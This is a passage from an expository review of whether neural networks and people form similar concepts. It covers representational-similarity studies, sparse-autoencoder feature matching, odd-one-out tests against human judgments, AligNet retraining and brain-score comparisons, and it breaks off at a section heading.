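But chunking works only for concepts that have useful parts, and most possible groupings have none. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the ways to sort 1,000 photographs into two groups have a description more than ten bits shorter than a full list of which photograph goes in which group. A network might have enough memory to store such a list when a person doesn't. Many real patterns may fall between these random groupings and a simple concept like *at least 300 spots*, combining thousands of slight clues. If the retinal pattern that indicates a person's sex is one of these, a network could learn all of it while people learned only the parts they could name.

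The claim that learners differ only in how long they take to learn a concept is true of idealised learners, but a person cannot learn a concept that would take 300 years.

### Growing a concept from a seed

People often teach each other concepts with very little effort. Hu gives the example of telling someone that avocados are edible. Even if the listener has never seen an avocado, a few examples or a short description are usually enough to teach her what one is. An English speaker can teach a Chinese speaker the word *horse* with one dictionary entry, because both know what horses are. Someone from a place with no horses would need a long account of their anatomy and behaviour.

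Hu proposes that a small seed can pass on a concept when two agents share a world. The proposal treats everything a learner has experienced as one long record, I, and a concept as one part of a split of that record. In a video of a cat, part A might be the pixels that show the cat, and part B all the others. The two parts must together be enough to recover the whole video, and the video plus either part must be enough to recover the other part. The excess of the split is the number of extra bits it takes to describe the parts separately:

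K(A) + K(B) − K(I)

A split that put the cat's left half in one part and its right half in the other would have a large excess, because both descriptions would have to cover the same fur.

To pass on the concept, the sender gives the receiver a seed by pointing out the cat in the first frame. In later frames, the receiver assigns each disputed patch to whichever part lets it be described in fewer bits. A patch of fur is easy to describe once the receiver has a description of the cat, so the concept spreads through the video. The seed is far smaller than the full set of cat pixels because the receiver computes the rest, and a longer seed would leave less to compute.

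Hu proves that the seeds for the two parts must together contain at least as many bits as the excess of the split they pick out, apart from small logarithmic terms. Small seeds can therefore pick out only a split with a small excess, but the proof doesn't show that every split with a small excess has small seeds. A small excess also doesn't make a split useful. Hu points out that putting the entire record in one part and nothing in the other has almost no excess. Hu expects competition between parts, each with limited computing power, to rule out useless splits like this one.

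The proposal includes proofs and sketches of how to apply it to text, using a language model's probabilities to measure description length. It includes no experiments, and nobody has shown that a seed chosen this way passes a concept from one system to another, let alone to a person.

It also assumes that the sender and receiver use the same procedure, which is true of two copies of one program but might not be true of a person and a network. Given a red rectangle as a seed, the networks that preferred colour would probably grow the concept *red*, while many people would grow *rectangle*. Hu hopes that seeds could help people examine a large model's concepts when humans have no name for them. The seed would then have to grow into the right concept in a human mind, and sharing a world with the model may not be enough for that. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves also had years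 of chess experience, which a beginner looking at the same positions would lack.

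## Do differently built networks represent the world alike?

Artificial networks are the easiest learners to compare, because researchers can build them differently, show them the same inputs and record every internal number. Researchers often compare networks by representational similarity, a score for how closely two systems match in which inputs they represent as alike. Matching the numbers one by one wouldn't work, because one network may represent a picture with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth in the other.

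### Cat, dog and jellyfish

Suppose three networks each receive separate pictures of a cat, a dog and a jellyfish. We can treat each network's representation of a picture as a point in space and measure the distances between the points.

| Distance | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to dog | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Cat to jellyfish | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Dog to jellyfish | 9 | 9 | 8 |

A nearest-neighbour score is the share of each item's closest neighbours that two networks have in common. In network A, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the dog's is the cat, and the jellyfish's is the cat. All three are the same in network B, so B scores 100% with A. In network C, the jellyfish's nearest neighbour is the dog and the other two are the same as in A, so C scores 67% with A.

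A global score uses all the distances. The most common one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network we make a table, K, of how similar every pair of inputs is, adjusted so that each row averages zero. Then

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The bottom line scales the total so that a score of 1 means the tables are identical apart from their overall size. Networks A and B score 0.88, while A and C score 0.96. CKA therefore ranks C as more similar to A than B is, the opposite of the ranking from comparing neighbours.

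A concept is a way of grouping cases, and comparing neighbours isn't enough to show whether two networks group cases alike. Network B places the cat almost as far from the dog as from the jellyfish, so it hardly groups cats and dogs together, but the neighbour score doesn't reflect this at all.

### Pictures and captions

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in a paper of that name. They claim that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with a photograph and a caption being like two shadows of the same object.

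Their best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the vision models. Even the best scores were modest, around 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

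Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to separate red things from blue things can ignore shape, but it can't if it must also predict which things will roll.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, a large network can get close to it, while small networks may settle for different approximations.
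- **Simplicity.** Networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit their data, and larger networks may do so more strongly. There are fewer simple solutions than complicated ones.

The argument from many tasks is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The argument from capacity assumes that different networks have the same best representation, which is part of the dispute. The argument from simplicity concerns the networks' own bias towards simplicity as well as the world. What is simple for a network may not be simple for a person, as with the networks that sorted by colour, so this bias could make networks' representations more like each other's but less like ours.

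### How much agreement is chance?

A raw similarity score can be high even when two networks have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes, both of which inflate scores, especially for large models.

Wider networks, which use more numbers to represent each input, can get higher CKA scores by chance. If two networks describe 1,024 items with thousands of random numbers each, they will share some patterns by accident. The chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. Width mostly doesn't affect neighbour overlap. If the networks are unrelated, each of an item's ten neighbours in one network has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is about 1% at any width.

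The other cause is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the best of 768 scores will usually be higher than the best of ten, even if all the scores are noise.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with the right pictures. They repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data many times, including the search for the best layers, and find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

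(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.27, so the large model's apparent advantage was due to chance.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global score. It stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They also found that the models became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. The pattern was similar for video and language, although the trend was clear only with the two larger video models.

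Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall layout. The evidence for local convergence is good, but the evidence against global convergence is weaker, since a correlation of 0.45 is not zero and the result depends on how they calibrate.

### What exactly converges?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. Either difference might explain why the trend weakened with CKA.

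To separate these, they needed a global score that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length. In network A, the tree links the cat to the dog and the cat to the jellyfish. Network B has the same tree, although its distances differ. Network C's tree links the jellyfish to the dog instead of the cat, so it shares one of A's two links.

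In vision and language models, the overlap between trees increased with ability even after calibration, much as neighbour overlap did. You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale. As they made this rule stricter, the scores fell and rose less with ability. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

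However, the strict settings are so demanding that two networks could have closely matching distances and still fail the test. A link that is 1% longer in one network than in the other counts for 0.99 at the most tolerant of the three main settings, 0.37 at the middle one and practically nothing at the strictest.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models studied, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared, so the tree score mostly measures whether models agree on nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they became more common as model size increased.

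They also question the calibration that removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of the best score over all layers depends on the layers most prone to accidental agreement, which may not be the layers that agree on the real data. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the best score changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, the trend with language-model size kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right.

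Even neighbour overlap depends on the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap collapses in larger collections if the number of neighbours stays the same. Larger collections test finer distinctions, since a cat photograph's ten nearest neighbours might be any other cats in a collection of a thousand, but all grey cats asleep on sofas in a collection of a million. When Shi and colleagues instead increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in two of their tests. This suggests that networks agree more on broad groups, such as cats, than on which cats are most alike.

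These disagreements are partly about what people mean by "the same representation". Stretching all the large distances in a network's representation would change its CKA score but leave each point's nearest neighbours unchanged. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple mathematical model, two learners with different training objectives can produce distances that have the same order but different sizes. Some of their predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the proof shows how this can happen but not that it explains real models.

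### Networks that have learned nothing

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones. If networks become alike by learning about the same world, the untrained ones should be less alike. The study covers 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights, Usama and Chang also compared versions with random weights.

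| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang infer that the models' shared design makes them similar from the start, and that training then reduces the similarity. The CKA figures are uncalibrated, and with only 800 problems and thousands of numbers per problem, chance could account for a good part of them. Chance can't account for the neighbour overlap, because the comparison used five neighbours out of 799, and unrelated networks would overlap by less than 1%.

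Even an untrained network probably gives similar numbers to texts that contain the same words in the same places. Two untrained networks would therefore agree on which texts are alike, though only in a very shallow way. The shuffling method would not correct for this agreement, because shuffling breaks the match between the two networks' inputs and so removes the agreement from the baseline. Researchers who want to know what networks have *learned* in common need untrained networks as a second baseline.

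Training may still make two models more alike in how they represent meaning while removing a shallow similarity in how they represent words, and a single score would combine the two changes. The result also matters less for comparisons of pictures with captions, because an untrained vision model and an untrained language model receive entirely different inputs. There is little reason to expect both to represent a cat as similar to a dog.

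Trained models also agree more in their earlier layers than in their later ones. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They suggest that models take in a problem in similar ways but work out their answers differently. Part of the drop may occur because the last layers prepare the next piece of text, and these models divide text into different pieces.

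The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). The reverse was true in mathematics, where the scores were 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. So two networks can represent a problem in similar ways even if neither represents it well.

### Splitting a network into features

The scores so far compare whole representations, and a high score doesn't identify any particular concept that two networks share. To find one, researchers need to divide a representation into parts. Individual units are poor candidates for these parts because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

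A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a network's internal states into many features, few of them active at once. It is itself a small network. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, use a common version that works as follows:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_lat))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the list of numbers inside the language model at one point in a text. The encoder, W_enc, computes a strength for each of several thousand features, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. TopK then keeps only the k strongest. The decoder, W_dec, has one direction for each feature, and it adds up the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths. The terms b and b_lat are adjustable offsets. Training makes the resulting copy, x̂, as close to x as possible. Because only a few features can contribute to each copy, each feature tends to specialise. To find out what a feature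 responds to, researchers read the passages where it is strongest.

### Mamba and two transformers

Mamba is a useful test of whether architecture matters. A transformer can access every earlier word in its context, while Mamba has to compress what came before into a running summary of fixed size. If architecture strongly shapes concepts, Mamba should have some features that transformers lack.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that a network's architecture has almost no effect on the concepts it learns. They ran two small models, Mamba-130m (a state space model) and Pythia-70m (a transformer), on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. They used sparse autoencoders to extract 12,288 features from Mamba and 32,768 from Pythia. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia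 feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. They counted a score above 0.35 as strong alignment, and 99.98% of Mamba's features met that standard.

That percentage is much less impressive than it sounds. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.35 means they share only about 519. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing that all the scores in the study lay between 0.23 and 0.41, and they acknowledge that they had no chance baseline.

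A baseline matters because each Mamba feature had 32,768 possible matches, and because features that are often active overlap regardless of what they represent. A feature active on 40% of tokens will score 0.40 with any feature active on every token. The paper doesn't report how often its features are active, so frequent activity could explain many of the matches. It would also explain why nearly all the scores fall in such a narrow band, which would be surprising if only some features were shared.

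*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the reverse. It reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and a transformer, but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and says that 5% of features are transferable. The paper is about improving Mamba, and these numbers come from a short appendix passage that doesn't explain how they were calculated.

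| | Nagaraj and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 Small |
| Autoencoder for Mamba | Expands 768 numbers to 12,288 features | Compresses 768 numbers to 230 |
| Main result | 99.98% of features have a match | 5% of features are transferable |

The two results may not conflict. Nagaraj and colleagues measured when features are active, and Mohan and colleagues also found high similarity on that measure. The low numbers are for what features do. A smoke alarm and a sprinkler are active on the same occasions, but you can't replace one with the other. Comparing activity therefore tests only the first of Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept, and not the second, which is that removing the feature would change what the model can do.

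The studies also differ in ways unrelated to function. Mamba and Pythia learned from the same large text collection, the Pile, while GPT-2 Small learned from other text. That difference alone could reduce the agreement. An autoencoder that compresses 768 numbers to 230 also tends to blend features instead of separating them, and blends are less likely to match. Neither study gives a reliable estimate of how many concepts Mamba shares with transformers.

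### Two dictionaries for one network

Matching features has a deeper problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Ognev and colleagues summarise this work as showing that most features do not match even when only the autoencoders' random seeds differ.

So a feature depends both on the network and on how one run of the tool happened to divide up the network's internal states. Two autoencoders could split the same internal state into different sets of features that reproduce it about equally well, much like the two equivalent descriptions of the gear.

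If only 5% of features match between two networks, the networks may be different, or the autoencoders used to find the features may have divided similar states differently. A match of nearly 100% is also suspicious, because it exceeds what researchers usually get from two autoencoders trained on a single network. For a fair comparison, researchers would first train several autoencoders on each network and measure how well those match each other. Only a match between the two networks that is lower than that would be evidence that the networks differ.

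Ognev and colleagues avoid the matching problem by training one set of features for four language models at once. The models have about a billion weights each and come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but any given feature, such as number 500, has to work for all four. Training also requires the features chosen for one model to help reconstruct the others.

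The shared set of features retained 96.6% of the variation that the separate autoencoders captured. For the same piece of text, about 59 of each model's 128 strongest features were common to all four models. The researchers then froze the features and attached Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different kind of attention. With the frozen features, it reached about 97% of the quality of its own autoencoder. This is better evidence than the Mamba studies that a change of architecture needn't require a new set of features.

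It shows that a common vocabulary can describe several networks. Because the training rewarded agreement, it is not evidence that this vocabulary is native to any of them, or that the models formed the same concepts on their own. The shared features also agreed only partly in function, as measures of how a feature relates to a model's input and output had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48 between models. Most of the shared features had no clear meaning. Only 10.6% of the descriptions that a program wrote for them passed the test for clarity, about the same as for the best of the separate autoencoders.

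### Shared data and shared habits

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that the world determined their concepts, because similarities in how the networks were built and trained could also explain it. Nearly all the networks in these studies learned by gradually adjusting their weights, and most are transformers, including the vision models. Language models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of web text. Usama and Chang cite Li and colleagues (2025), who identify overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similar representations.

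Comparing pictures with captions reduces this problem, since the language models had no pictures to learn from, but it doesn't remove it. Three of the five groups of vision models in Gröger and colleagues' test learned from captions or from labels that people had chosen, so they had already absorbed some human categories. The other two groups learned from images alone, but people had chosen what to photograph. Wikipedia's editors also chose each picture to go with its text.

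A stronger test would vary design and data separately. Researchers could train very different designs on identical data, then train one design on datasets with as little in common as possible, such as human text and recordings from automatic sensors. If the networks trained on different data still agreed much more than untrained networks do, shared human data would no longer be a plausible explanation. Mamba and Pythia differ in design but were both trained on the Pile, so comparing them is a test of the first kind. The match between them was not convincing. A convincing match would have shown that the difference in design mattered little, but not whether the concepts came from the world or from the Pile.

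Networks can also agree with each other and not with people, as Scimeca and colleagues' three architectures did when they all sorted by colour.

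## Do networks group things as people do?

Researchers usually compare a network's groupings with people's by giving both the odd-one-out task, in which a subject picks which of three items doesn't belong. *VICE* (2022) illustrates it with a suit, a flamingo and a car. A subject who considers the suit and the car the most similar pair, perhaps because people make both, picks the flamingo.

A vision network can do the task without instructions. Researchers show it the three pictures, measure how similar its representations are for each pair, and treat the picture outside the most similar pair as its choice. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

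The third item gives a context for comparing the other two. A cat goes with a fox if the third picture is a starfish, but probably not if it is a lynx. Answers to many triplets therefore show which similarities a subject relies on across a wide range of contexts.

The standard human data come from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Online, 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. People often disagree, because some triplets, such as lemons, a red telephone box and a gazelle, have no obvious answer. Even a perfect predictor would therefore match only about 67% of individual answers.

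### Textures and invisible patterns

People can easily recognize a hairless Sphynx cat in a photograph, but Robbins writes in *AI's vision problem* that many vision systems would take it for an elephant because they rely on surface texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this texture bias in 2019 with pictures that gave one thing the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet usually answered "elephant".

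This is compatible with Ritter and colleagues' finding that ImageNet networks preferred shape to colour, because a network could prefer texture to shape and shape to colour. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures with scrambled textures, the networks relied on shape much more. The texture bias therefore came at least partly from the original training pictures, in which texture was a reliable clue.

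Adversarial images are a stranger case. These are pictures that someone has altered very slightly in order to make a network misread them. In the best-known example, from 2014, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues then changed the picture, x, as follows:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

J is the network's error, and ε is a very small number. For each pixel value, sign(∇J) is +1 if raising the value would increase the error and −1 if raising it would reduce the error. The new picture looked the same to people, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Such small changes can have a large effect because there are more than 100,000 of them and they all push the result in the same direction.

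Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network fooled this way is responding to real patterns in the pictures, not malfunctioning. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network only on pictures like this, nearly all of which looked mislabelled to people. The new network still classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. So the patterns that people couldn't see must also occur in unaltered pictures of cats, where they help to predict the label.

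If this is right, networks can form concepts of their own that predict well but that people don't perceive. Ordinary use wouldn't reveal that these concepts differ from people's, because ordinary pictures of cats contain the invisible patterns as well as the visible cat.

### Good at labels, worse at broad kinds

These experiments used image classifiers from the 2010s. Later work has looked for mismatches in ordinary pictures too. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched people's similarity judgments, while its training data and training task mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly. That makes sense, since a crown and a throne look nothing alike and people connect them because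 of their role in society.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested where the disagreements lie. They collected odd-one-out answers from 473 people for a dataset called Levels, which has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets compare things from broadly different categories, fine triplets compare things within one category, and class-boundary triplets test whether the subject can tell where a category ends.

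One standard image classifier matched people on only 36% of the coarse triplets, barely better than guessing. A larger classifier of the same design matched them on 94% of the class-boundary triplets. Both results follow from how classifiers learn, because training rewards a network for labelling a lizard correctly whether it represents lizards as more like fish or more like leaves. The smaller classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

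*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the vision models picked the cat because of features such as background colour and texture. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from text as well as images, scored about the same as the better vision models on Levels, or slightly higher. Both Gemini models are more than a year old, so newer models may have closed some of the gap.

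In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind the choices. They worked mainly with VGG-16, an older image classifier, and calculated its choices for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs. They then searched for a small set of properties, or dimensions, that would predict the choices, and needed 70 for the network and 68 for people.

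Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as *food-related*, *round* and *green*. But raters who didn't know which dimensions came from the network judged that most of the human dimensions described what things are. They judged that the network's dimensions more often described how things look, or a mix of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency. It was weaker in CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text.

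Some dimensions with the same name also differed between people and the network. Both people and VGG-16 had a dimension that looked like *animal*, but in the network, some cages and wire mesh scored high on it and some actual animals scored very low. A researcher who saw only the highest-scoring pictures could easily have concluded that the network had the human concept.

### Categories without typical members

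Language models have an advantage over vision networks here, because they learn from text in which people have already sorted things into animals, furniture and so on. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people on 1,049 items in 34 categories, using ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s.

They first sorted each model's representations of the words into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the two groupings matched, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. At their best layers, the models averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that represent a word by the words that appear near it, also did about as well as modern language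 models. Broad human categories thus seem easy to learn from patterns of word use, as the view that shared language brings shared concepts would predict.

The models did much worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each model's representation of an item, such as *robin*, was to its representation of the category, such as *bird*. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

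Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a grouping by

L = I(X;C) + β × D

I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is, so it is lower when there are fewer groups. D is the average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group. The researchers set β, the weight on distance, to 1. A lower L means a more efficient grouping, and the models' clusters always had a lower L than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient concepts that preserve finer distinctions.

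This conclusion is doubtful, because k-means, the method for finding the clusters, works by making D small. Suppose a network places four animals on a line by size, with a sparrow at 1, a bat at 2, an ostrich at 8 and a cow at 9. K-means puts the sparrow with the bat and the ostrich with the cow. This grouping reveals 1 bit and has an average squared distance of 0.25, so L is 1.25. Sorting the same animals into birds and mammals also reveals 1 bit, but the average squared distance is 12.25, so L is 13.25. The human grouping has a higher L because the distances come from the network. If we measured distances by people's judgments of similarity, the human grouping would probably have the lower L.

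The agreement on broad categories and the weak match on typicality don't depend on L, so they are much better evidence.

### Human-like dimensions in language models

In the same year, Du, Fu and colleagues reported in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) that language models group objects much as people do. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from models about the 1,854 THINGS objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) names the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which handled text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handled images.

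Du and colleagues summarised each model's choices with 66 dimensions. Each object scores zero or more on every dimension, with most scores being zero, and two objects count as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. People could interpret the dimensions, which included an *animal-related* one and one for fine-grained patterns. The researchers conclude that the models' concepts share fundamental features with human concepts but aren't identical to them.

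These findings are compatible with those of Shani and colleagues, partly because random triplets rarely test fine distinctions. Researchers often sort the THINGS objects into 27 broad categories, such as animals, food and furniture. If these categories were equally large, the three objects in a random triplet would come from three different categories 89% of the time, and from the same category only once in 729 times. A model could therefore do very well on the task without distinguishing typical birds from unusual ones.

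The studies also measured different things. Du and colleagues used the models' answers, whereas Shani and colleagues used distances between internal representations, some of them taken from the input layer, before any further processing. A model may answer that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin even if its representation of *robin* isn't especially close to its representation of *bird*.

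It is less clear what makes a language model's answers more like people's. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 128 objects. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, best predicted agreement with people. Part of this effect may be superficial, since models without this training may answer such questions less reliably.

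Model size predicted agreement with people on its own, but not once the researchers accounted for other features of the models. GPT-5.4, by far the most capable model in the comparison, agreed with people less than some open models that do worse on standard tests of ability. FastText, another older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, agreed with people notably well. These results count against the idea that learners' concepts become more like ours as the learners become more capable. A very capable model may instead distinguish between objects in ways people usually don't, though the study didn't test this.

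Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from training on images, which predicted slightly lower agreement with people after adjustment for other features. By contrast, Xinhua (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found multimodal models' choices more consistent with people's. Studdiford and colleagues tested few multimodal models, so it remains unclear whether training on images increases agreement.

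Learning from images seems to help models with some kinds of concept. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,400 words. The models resembled people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on features related to movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual features. We would expect these results if text conveys little about physical experiences such as riding a bicycle.

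### Retraining a network on human judgments

When a network doesn't group things as people do, researchers can try to teach it. The DeepMind team's method, AligNet, uses the human answers from THINGS. These cover too few pictures to retrain a large network directly, because it would memorise them and forget much of what it had learned. So the method has three steps:

1. **Train a teacher.** The researchers take a strong vision model, freeze its weights and add a small adapter, which turns its representation x into Wx + b. They train only W and b, so that the adapted representations predict people's answers. The teacher matched 61.7% of them, not far below the limit of about 67%.
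2. **Generate new judgments.** The teacher sorts about a million ImageNet pictures into broad clusters. The researchers draw triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and record how likely the teacher is to choose each pair.
3. **Retrain other networks.** They adjust all the weights of each student network until its similarities give nearly the same probabilities as the teacher's.

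The table shows how often the networks matched the majority human answer on Levels before and after this retraining.

| Kind of triplet | Before | After | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A network can score higher than people because individuals often disagree with the majority. The networks improved most on the coarse triplets, where they had been weakest. Their uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

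Retraining on human groupings also helped the networks with some ordinary tasks. When they had to learn a category from a single labelled picture, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better on every test in which the new pictures came from different subtypes than the training pictures. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

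In its first step, AligNet can change only the distances between the networks' concepts, not the concepts themselves. The frozen network calculates the same numbers as before, and the adapter only combines them in new proportions, so it can't add any information about a picture. The information the teacher uses to tell animals from plants was already in those numbers, but other properties had more influence on the similarities.

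The students could have changed more, since all their weights were trainable. But the method penalises large weight changes to preserve what the network had already learned, and nobody has shown that the students gained new features.

Even so, changing the distances can change a concept, because it changes how the network groups new cases. Before retraining, a network given one lizard labeled "animal" might have extended the label to leaves with a similar texture. After retraining, it is more likely to extend the label to other animals. Most plausibly, the networks didn't form these broad groupings on their own but could learn them, though it took millions of human judgments to teach them.

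However, AligNet teaches only one way of grouping things. Robbins points out that people put a mug with the glasses when they fill a cupboard, but pack it by size and shape when they move house. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore this kind of context. Sotala proposed copying the way people form concepts, whereas AligNet copies an average of the results.

### Comparisons with brains

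Researchers can also compare a network with the brain directly, without using people's answers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used fMRI, a brain scan that tracks blood flow. In 22 of them, researchers gave a person and a language model the same material, such as a story, then fitted a linear formula to predict the person's brain activity from the model's internal numbers. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the model's brain score.

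Larger models tend to have higher brain scores, and some of the studies also found gains from instruction tuning. López-Cardona and colleagues think the evidence as a whole supports the idea that models and brains converge on similar representations. But larger models also give the formula more numbers to use. One of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, and once it corrected for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

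A linear formula can convert a gear's speed and temperature exactly into their sum and difference, so a network that represented one pair would get a perfect score with a brain area that represented the other. A high score therefore shows that information about the brain's activity is easy to extract from the network, but not that the network divides up that information as the brain does.

Du and colleagues also report a strong match between their models' dimensions and activity in several brain areas, including ones that respond especially to faces and to places. Because those dimensions came from the models' choices, they are better evidence of how the models group things than a formula fitted to thousands of internal numbers. But language could explain the match, since the models learned from text written by people whose brains have these areas.

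A network that never reads text avoids this problem. In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, Guo, Chen and colleagues trained networks to detect whether a picture belonged to a given category. Each network learned its own list of 20 numbers for each of 1,000 categories. The similarities between categories, averaged over 30 networks, had correlations of 0.14 and 0.29 with two models of human meaning. For individual networks, the correlations were typically below 0.1. The concepts also partly matched activity in the brain's higher visual areas. So a little of the human pattern appears without text, although people chose the categories.

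Guo and colleagues also passed concepts between networks. One network learned 100 categories and another learned 99 of them. A third, small network learned to translate the first network's lists into the second's, then translated the list for the missing category. Using that list and no examples, the second network answered correctly 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two networks' concepts were only loosely similar, with a correlation of 0.35, so a partial match was enough to communicate something useful.

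### The same answer for different reasons

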